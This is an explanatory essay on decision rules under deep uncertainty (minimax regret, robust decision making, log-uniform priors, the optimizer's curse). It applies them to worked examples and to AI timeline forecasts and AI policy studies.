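*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) summarizes the standard approach to choosing without probabilities. The decision maker lists the options and the possible states of the world, then discards any option if another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. This removes nothing in Example B, because each option is better in part of the range. Dominitz and Manski say that a rule for choosing among the remaining options can be reasonable, but that none is best.

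One such rule, maximin, picks the option with the best worst case. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, where an option's regret in a given state is how far it falls short of the best option available in that state. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of methods in climate economics, criticizes maximin for often being too conservative.

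For Example B, treat each possible chance of disaster as a state and measure regret as a share of what the disaster would destroy:

- Buying the precaution is most wasteful if the chance is 1 in 100 million. The regret is then almost the whole price, or 0.01% of the potential loss ($1 million).
- Going without it is worst if the chance is 1 in 100. The expected loss is 1%, and the precaution would have cost 0.01%, so the regret is 0.99% ($99 million).

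The rule clearly favours buying, without giving any value in the range a probability.

But minimax regret uses only the two ends of the range. The largest regret from buying is the threshold minus the lower bound, and the largest regret from going without is the upper bound minus the threshold, so the rule says to buy whenever the average of the two bounds is above the threshold. In Example B, this means acting on the ordinary midpoint of 1 in 200. Minimax regret provides a reason to use that midpoint, since dollars add up on an ordinary scale, but whoever sets the upper bound still largely determines the answer.

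The table shows what happens when the bounds move:

| Range for the chance of disaster | Interval alone | Maximin | Minimax regret | Log-uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 100 | Undecided | Buy | Buy | Buy |
| 1 in a trillion to 1 in 100 | Undecided | Buy | Buy | Buy |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1,000 | Undecided | Buy | Buy | Don't buy |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 8,000 | Undecided | Buy | Don't buy | Don't buy |
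| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 20,000 | Don't buy | Don't buy | Don't buy | Don't buy |

With the lower bound at 1 in 100 million, maximin switches to buying the precaution when the upper bound passes 1 in 10,000, minimax regret at about 1 in 5,000, and the log-uniform prior at about 1 in 860. Adding one far-fetched case to the top of the range can therefore make either of the first two rules recommend the precaution. Defenders of those rules can fairly answer that the log-uniform prior also depends on the upper bound, and that a rule that uses only two values makes it obvious what to argue about.

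The choice of states can matter even more than the bounds. If the two states are "disaster" and "no disaster", going without the precaution risks a regret of nearly $10 billion, while buying it risks $1 million. Under the rule, the operator should then pay up to $5 billion for the precaution, even if the chance of disaster were known to be 1 in 100 million. To avoid this, the operator should apply the rule only to questions that have no usable probabilities and use ordinary averages for everything else.

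*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) combines the two. It builds 100 versions of the models that economists use to plan climate policy. Within each version, it averages over the uncertain parameters to find the best policy. It then uses minimax regret to choose among the resulting policies, because experts disagree about how likely each version is to be right.

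### Robust decision making

Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and others developed at the research organization RAND, starts from a proposed plan and searches for the conditions under which it would fail. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) presents it as an alternative to planning for a best-estimate future. The inputs are candidate plans, the goals they should meet, ranges for the uncertain factors, and at least one model that connects them. Analysts test each plan against thousands of combinations of values and look for what the failures have in common. They then improve the plan, often by adding a signal that would trigger a change of course, and repeat the test. The result is a short list of plans and a description of the conditions under which each one fails.

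The people affected take part throughout. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that relying on predictions can undermine trust when experts and decision makers are both bound to be surprised.

The method is most useful when it leads to a better option. Suppose the operator in Example B looks for one and finds a cheaper precaution that costs $100,000 and removes 95% of the risk. The table shows the total expected cost, including the price:

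| Chance of disaster | No precaution | Cheaper precaution | Full precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $100 million | $5.1 million | $1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 million | $600,000 | $1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 million | $150,000 | $1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100,000 | $105,000 | $1 million |
| 1 in a million | $10,000 | $100,500 | $1 million |

The cheaper precaution never costs much more than doing nothing, and it beats the full one unless the chance of disaster is above about 1 in 560. The operator could install it now and upgrade if near misses or tests suggest a chance that high. An operator using minimax regret would still choose the full precaution, because the cheaper one could cost $4.1 million more than necessary at the top of the range. The adaptive plan is better only if warning signs would appear before the disaster.

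Analysts often summarize robustness as the share of simulated futures in which a plan does well, but this can reintroduce a prior unnoticed. The cheaper precaution beats the full one in 88% of futures if the operator spaces the simulated chances of disaster evenly by order of magnitude, but in only 18% if the spacing is even on an ordinary scale. It is safer to report that the cheaper precaution does worse than the full one when the chance of disaster exceeds 1 in 560, because that threshold doesn't depend on the spacing.

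### Two applications to AI policy

In the RAND study *Managing AI's Economic Future*, Sytsma (2025) applied robust decision making to automation policy. The model distinguishes between automation that takes over people's work and automation that improves processes machines already perform. Sytsma tested 81 combinations of incentives and disincentives in thousands of scenarios, which varied how fast automation spreads, how much it raises productivity, and how much different tasks depend on each other. The measures included growth in income and inequality, regret, and how often each policy met its goals.

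Every top-performing package included strong incentives for improving existing automation, whatever the goal. Whether to also encourage the automation of new tasks depended mainly on how hard those tasks are to automate and how quickly automation spreads by itself. So the government could adopt those incentives without a forecast and concentrate its research on these two questions. But the results hold only within one economic model.

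Exploratory modelling of this kind is still rare for AI. *tactical and operational exploratory modeling for ai*, a 2026 forum post, notes that there are many probabilistic forecasts of AI timelines and risks but reports finding no exploratory modelling.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses minimax regret to study how a regulator should divide an AI company's computing power before anyone knows how well safety research works. The scenario starts with 50% going to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, and assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan considers 13 possibilities for safety research. In some of them it is less productive, in others its results carry over poorly to stronger models, and in three it also speeds up capabilities.

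For each of the 13 possibilities, Gan finds the division that gives the lowest chance of catastrophe within limits on delay and on what customers lose. The regret of any other division is how many percentage points higher its chance of catastrophe is. In the main case, the rule keeps capability research at 50%, raises safety research to 14.5%, and takes the increase from customers. Its largest regret is 5.9 points. Learning whether safety research speeds up capabilities would reduce that regret to zero, while learning whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it at all. Gan reached this result without giving any of the possibilities a probability.

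A division with small regret can still carry a very large risk. The chosen division leaves a 58% chance of catastrophe if safety research works as the scenario assumes. If the danger continues after AI reaches its final level of capability, the chance is 99.25%, compared with 99.98% under the original division. This difference of less than one percentage point barely affects regret, but it raises the chance of survival from about 0.02% to 0.75%. Gan acknowledges that measuring regret in percentage points compresses differences near 100%, and that using accumulated hazard instead could change which division ranks best.

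## Choosing what to do and stating the result

Turning a forecast into a decision requires knowing what is at stake. Example B includes the stakes, but Example A is only about when the project will succeed, so we need to add a decision to it. Suppose success will harm anyone who is unprepared for it. Preparing costs a tenth as much as being caught unprepared, and the preparations last four years. Preparing then minimizes average cost whenever the chance of success in the next four years is above 10%.

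Suppose also that growth in the available computation slows after four years, from tenfold a year to about 1.6 times a year, which is a fifth of an order of magnitude. The first four orders of magnitude take four years and the other six take thirty, so the project succeeds within 34 years.

Under the log-uniform prior, the chance of success within the first four years is still 40%, or ten percentage points a year. After that it rises by only two points a year, so the median time to success moves from five years to nine. Someone with this prior should prepare at once. Under the prior that treats every value of the requirement as equally likely, the chance of success within the first four years is one in a million, and preparing isn't worthwhile until about year 25.

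### Both examples under every method

| Method | Example A | Action | Example B | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary midpoint | Success in 32 years | Wait | 1 in 200 | Buy |
| Logarithmic midpoint | Success in 9 years | Wait | 1 in 100,000 | Don't buy |
| Uniform prior | 1 in a million within four years | Wait | Mean of 1 in 200 | Buy |
| Log-uniform prior | 40% within four years | Prepare | Mean of 1 in 1,400 | Buy |
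| Set of log-uniform priors | 20% to 40%, if the upper bound is 10¹⁰ to 10²⁰ | Prepare | Mean of 1 in 11,500 to 1 in 1,400 | Undecided |
| Interval alone | 0 to 34 years | Undecided | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 100 | Undecided |
| Minimax regret | Being caught unprepared is the larger regret | Prepare | Going without is the larger regret | Buy |
| Sensitivity analysis | Later growth decides whether to renew | Measure growth | The side of 1 in 10,000 decides | Investigate |
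| Refusing to quantify | No date | Take steps that help at any date | No probability | Follow the default |

If two advisers in Example B gave the opposite ends of the range as their estimates, the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds would equal the two midpoints.

Which scale is more cautious depends on the problem. The uniform prior puts nearly all its probability near the top of the range. In Example B that means a high risk, so the operator buys the precaution, but in Example A it means success is far off, so people don't prepare.

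The logarithmic midpoint in Example A is also the median of the log-uniform prior, yet the two rows lead to opposite actions. The preparations take four years, so a planner who hears only "nine years" has no reason to start before year five, but there is a 42% chance that the project succeeds before then.

A sensitivity analysis can understate how useful it is to track a quantity. If growth after year four could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1 order of magnitude a year, the size of the requirement would explain 77% of the variance in the date, growth would explain 10%, and their interaction would explain the rest. But people can track growth, whereas they can learn the requirement only by running the project. Whether to renew the preparations also depends on growth. After four failures, the log-uniform prior gives a 13% chance of success in the next four years, which is just enough to justify renewing.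 If growth turns out to be below 0.15 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.2, the chance is too low.

### When to find out more first

The operator in Example B might be able to pay for research before choosing. Without research, an operator with the log-uniform prior buys the precaution for $1 million. There is a two-thirds chance that research would show the risk to be below 1 in 10,000. The operator would then skip the precaution, saving $1 million but accepting an expected loss of about $109,000. Learning the true probability is therefore worth two-thirds of the $891,000 net saving, or about $594,000.

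Research that reveals only whether the risk is above or below 1 in 10,000 is worth just as much, because the choice depends only on that. Learning whether the risk is above 1 in 1,000 is worth only about $110,000, because the expected loss still averages $869,000 when the risk is below that level, so going without the precaution saves little. Research is worth nothing to the operator if no possible result would change the choice.

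The answer can also come too late to be worth waiting for. Suppose the activity runs for a year at constant risk, and the operator goes without the precaution until a free study is finished. Each month of waiting costs about $600,000 on average, which is roughly what the answer is worth. So if the study takes longer than a month, the operator should buy the precaution now. The operator should do the research first if the activity can be postponed at little expense, or if the answer will arrive while most of the risk still lies ahead.

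A better option can be worth nearly as much as perfect knowledge. The cheaper precaution from the previous section costs $100,000, removes 95% of the risk, and is available today. Under the log-uniform prior, its average total cost is $462,000, which is $538,000 less than the full precaution. When the operator has this option, learning the true probability is worth only about $228,000 more.

### Planning for early and late AI

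In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord applies this kind of reasoning to AI. He argues that most people should stop choosing between short and long timelines and give serious weight to both. His own 80% interval for the arrival of transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years, with a median of 2038. By transformative AI he means, roughly, a system that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress.

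One of his arguments is that well-informed people disagree. A narrow forecast implies that nearly everyone who disagrees with it is wrong, even though they may have evidence or experience that the forecaster lacks. He also points out that the best-known forecasters have wide distributions. Daniel Kokotajlo, known for expecting AI soon, thought 2028 the most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but gave only a 27% chance of it arriving by then. His 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050.

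The second argument is stronger than the first. Disagreement is a reason to give other people's forecasts some weight, but that weight depends on how accurate their past forecasts were. Disagreement doesn't require treating every view as equally likely.

Ord draws practical conclusions from the wide interval. A book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and influence people. He gives a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives first, so a book project keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time once they allow for AI.

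The 80% depends on his forecast, though. One reader of the essay gave a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years. If automation would make the book useless, the book keeps only half its value under that forecast. The calculation also assumes that the book is equally valuable no matter when it comes out, as long as it comes out in time.

Ord wants governments, civil society and academics to hedge by doing more to prepare for transformative AI arriving early, when the world would be least ready. A mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as if it won't. Waiting for certainty is a mistake, because it will probably come only when AI is already transforming the world. But Ord suspects that people who specialize in AI risk have gone beyond hedging and are betting on an early arrival. He thinks they undervalue slow work such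 as founding research fields and training students.

The same reader replied that most of them should still focus on AI arriving early, because their work can make more difference in that case. Fewer people are working on the problem now, the danger is probably greater if AI comes soon, and it is easier to plan for a world that resembles today's. Work aimed at early arrival also tends to remain useful if AI comes late, while the reverse is less often true.

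Whether leverage justifies putting early arrival first depends on how large the leverage is. If the chance of early arrival is 20%, an hour spent preparing for it must do more than four times as much good if AI comes early as an hour spent preparing for late arrival does if AI comes late. If the chance is 50%, any advantage is enough. So some of the disagreement about leverage is actually disagreement about when AI will arrive.

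Forethought's rough research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares the leverage of different kinds of work on shorter and longer timelines. It estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be worth 30% to 50% more if AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 than if that happens by 2027, mainly because early automation is more likely to concentrate power in a few hands. Someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore have more leverage in the 2027 case only if they could cut it by more than 1.3 to 1.5 points there.

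Forethought thinks that researchers who can start immediately may well manage this, but that donors may not, because it is hard to spend large sums well quickly. It finds that work on problems other than takeover has the most leverage if AI takes more than ten years to arrive. These estimates rest on judgements about politics decades ahead, but they are a good reason not to give everyone the same advice.

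In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord accepted that work aimed at an early arrival of AI has special advantages, but he still wants a balanced portfolio. Another reader warned that AI companies can use the leverage argument to justify racing ahead, on the grounds that if AI is coming soon, careful people should be the ones to build it.

### Forecasts from late 2026

Later forecasts also differ widely, partly because they are about different milestones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's forecasts from April and May. The others in the table are from later in the year. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) covers the forecast of Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the AI Futures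 Project's forecast. Christiano gave his to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026), and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, appears in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
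| Demis Hassabis | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Shane Legg | "Minimal AGI", roughly an AI that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can | 65% before 2028 (provisional) |
| AI Futures Project | AI is better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence could overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year |
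| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

The panel's milestone is demanding because a single occupation that is hard for AI can delay it. The panel's median date of 2050 also assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such an AI exists, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Without that condition, the median would be somewhere in the late 2050s. Christiano and the AI Futures Project instead assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

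Legg's forecast and the panel's are compatible, since an AI that can do what a typical person can may still fall well short of the best professionals. But forecasters also disagree about the same milestone. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert at about 20%, and Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%. Both thought that either figure was high enough to require a serious plan, so their disagreement doesn't affect the decision to make one.

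Forecasts have also moved quickly, and not always in the same direction. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) shows that several forecasters pushed their median dates for a superhuman AI coder further into the future during 2025. In early 2026, two of them brought their medians forward by about a year and a half. In August, the AI Futures Project wrote in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* that it felt "somewhat more confident". Three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI itself accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of that below 4%. Patel explains in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that, within about three months, he went from expecting superintelligence in most of a decade or more to expecting it by 2030.

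Forecasters who expect to revise an estimate in a particular direction should revise it now. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* notes that everyone in its data who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. That could mean they had been updating too slowly, or that they were all reacting to the same news.

The record of the past 18 months also supports earlier dates. Todd (2026) scored several groups of forecasters in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that superforecasters, experts and Todd himself had mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers were asked when AI would solve an open mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, and their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one Millennium Prize problem in September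 2026.

This is a good reason to put more weight on early dates than the panel did. It doesn't rule out late ones, because most of the errors concerned benchmarks, mathematics and revenue, and forecasters who expected little effect on employment or GDP so far were right. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at a little under 50%, and says a plan is bad if it fails in either case, whether such AI comes in 2027 or later.

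### The optimizer's curse

When someone compares many uncertain risks and acts on the largest, the estimate for that risk is usually too high, even if each estimate was equally likely to err in either direction. This happens because overestimated risks are more likely to top the list. Suppose threat A has a 0.25% chance of causing extinction and threat B has a 1% chance. An analyst who gets B right but overestimates A eightfold will put A at 2% and wrongly rank it first. This bias, called the optimizer's curse, gets worse with noisier estimates and longer lists.

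*Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, June 2026) simulated an evaluator estimating the probabilities of 100 existential threats. The true probabilities started at 1 in 10 million, and threats with ten times the risk were a tenth as common. Each estimate had about a 68% chance of falling within two orders of magnitude of the truth. The threat with the highest estimate typically appeared to have a 1% risk, when its true risk was closer to 1 in a million. The median overestimate was 60,000-fold.

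Most of this follows from the assumptions. The largest of 100 random errors is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above average. With a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, that error is a factor of 100,000. Differences between the true risks do little to offset it, because 90% of the risks are between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million. One commenter objected that real threats differ by far more.

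A simpler model shows how much the spread matters. Let the logarithms of both the true risks and the errors follow bell curves, with standard deviations of τ and σ orders of magnitude. The top estimate out of 100 is then about 2.5√(τ² + σ²) orders of magnitude above the average, and errors account for a share σ²/(τ² + σ²) of that. The typical overestimate, in orders of magnitude, is therefore

2.5σ² / √(τ² + σ²)

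| Spread of the true risks (τ) | Overestimate if σ = 1 | Overestimate if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.43, as in titotal's model | 200-fold | 80,000-fold |
| 2 | 13-fold | 3,400-fold |
| 4 | 4-fold | 170-fold |

In reply to the commenter, titotal reran the simulation with more varied threats and smaller errors, and the median overestimate was still more than 100-fold. So the top estimate is probably too high under a wide range of assumptions, but the 50,000 in the title depends on the specific assumptions chosen.

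A budget should depend on the mean true risk, so dividing the estimate by the median overestimate would also be wrong when setting one. Under titotal's assumptions, a threat with an estimated risk of 1% has a median true risk of about 1 in 3 million but a mean true risk of about 1 in 85,000, because a few of the threats with that estimate really are dangerous.

If all the estimates are equally noisy, the curse doesn't change which threat to work on, since the one with the highest estimate is still the best choice. It can change the answer when some estimates are noisier than others. titotal also simulated 50 well-studied threats, with typical errors of one order of magnitude, and 50 speculative ones, with typical errors of two. The top speculative threat typically looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-studied one, but was actually a quarter as dangerous.

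titotal suspects that AI's place at the top of many lists began with an overestimate of this kind, which later researchers then copied. A critic replied that several people identified the danger independently, before anyone ranked it, and that others accepted it because of the arguments and later evidence. The simulation can't decide between these accounts. Its evaluator knows nothing about a threat except one noisy estimate, so it leaves out the evidence that the two sides disagree about. The critic also pointed out that a threat with a high but very uncertain estimate is a good candidate for research, because so many people's priorities depend on the answer.

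### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Averages have a related weakness when there is no limit to the possible loss. Suppose a stranger tells the operator in Example B about a separate danger that has a one in a trillion chance of causing a loss of $10²⁰. The expected loss is $100 million, about 14 times that of the original disaster. Someone else can always name a larger loss and claim the whole budget. Philosophers call a rule fanatical if it accepts such claims.

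One remedy is to cap the loss at the most that could be lost. All the wealth in the world is less than $10¹⁵, so with this cap the expected loss is below $1,000. This works for money, but less well for someone who counts every person who might ever live, because that number has no obvious limit.

Another remedy is to ignore any probability below some cutoff, such as one in a million. The cutoff has to apply to the total risk, not to each run of an activity. A one in two million chance of disaster per run becomes a 0.5% chance over 10,000 runs, and an operator who judged each run separately would ignore it. The choice of cutoff is also arbitrary.

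The optimizer's curse suggests that a better response is to use a sceptical prior, which gives larger claimed losses lower probabilities. Nobody can measure a one in a trillion chance of something that has never happened, so the figure is nearly all error. Out of many such claims, the one with the largest expected loss is therefore likely to be among the most exaggerated. If the probability falls at least as fast as the claimed loss rises, claiming a larger loss doesn't raise the expected loss.

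Example B doesn't have this problem, because most of its expected loss comes from an order of magnitude with a one-in-six probability. The tournament experts' 3% chance of extinction from AI isn't tiny either. But a decision should depend on how much an action changes the probability. Someone whose work would lower the chance of extinction by one in a trillion is relying on a tiny probability, even if extinction itself is quite likely.

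### Stating the result

*AI 2027* is a well-known example of how a single date can mislead. Many readers took 2027 as a firm prediction. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year when they published the scenario, and that their medians were later. Ord remarks that people treat a date as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened.

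The most likely date, the median and the mean can be far apart. In Example A with slowing growth, the most likely years are the first four, the median is nine years and the mean is about twelve. A useful statement of the result includes:

- **What the forecast is about.** This means the exact milestone, the date of the forecast, and any condition, such as that nobody slows AI down.
- **At least three percentiles.** The 10th, 50th and 90th are a good choice. If the event may never happen, the forecaster should give that probability separately. For a risk, the mean belongs here too.
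- **The source of each bound.** A reader should be able to tell a physical limit from a guess.
- **The input that decides the answer**, with the value at which the decision changes.
- **What would change the forecast.** Naming the evidence in advance makes it harder to explain away later.

For general audiences, even three percentiles may be too many. Ord suggests telling policymakers that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. This wording conveys both the danger of an early arrival and the chance of a longer wait.

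A forecaster could state the result for Example A like this:

> The project has a 10% chance of succeeding within one year, a 50% chance within nine years and a 90% chance within 29 years. These figures come from assigning equal probability to each order of magnitude from 1 to 10¹⁰ times the computation already tried. The lower bound comes from past failures and the upper bound is an assumption. People should prepare now, and renew their preparations in year four if computation is still growing by at least 0.15 orders of magnitude a year.

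And for Example B:

The chance of disaster has a 10th percentile of 1 in 25 million, a median of 1 in 100,000 and a 90th percentile of 1 in 400. The mean is 1 in 1,400, so the full precaution is worth its $1 million price if the only alternative is no precaution. This conclusion depends on the assumed upper bound of 1 in 100. The precaution would no longer be worth buying if evidence lowered that bound below 1 in 860, or if the activity ran safely 10,000 times.
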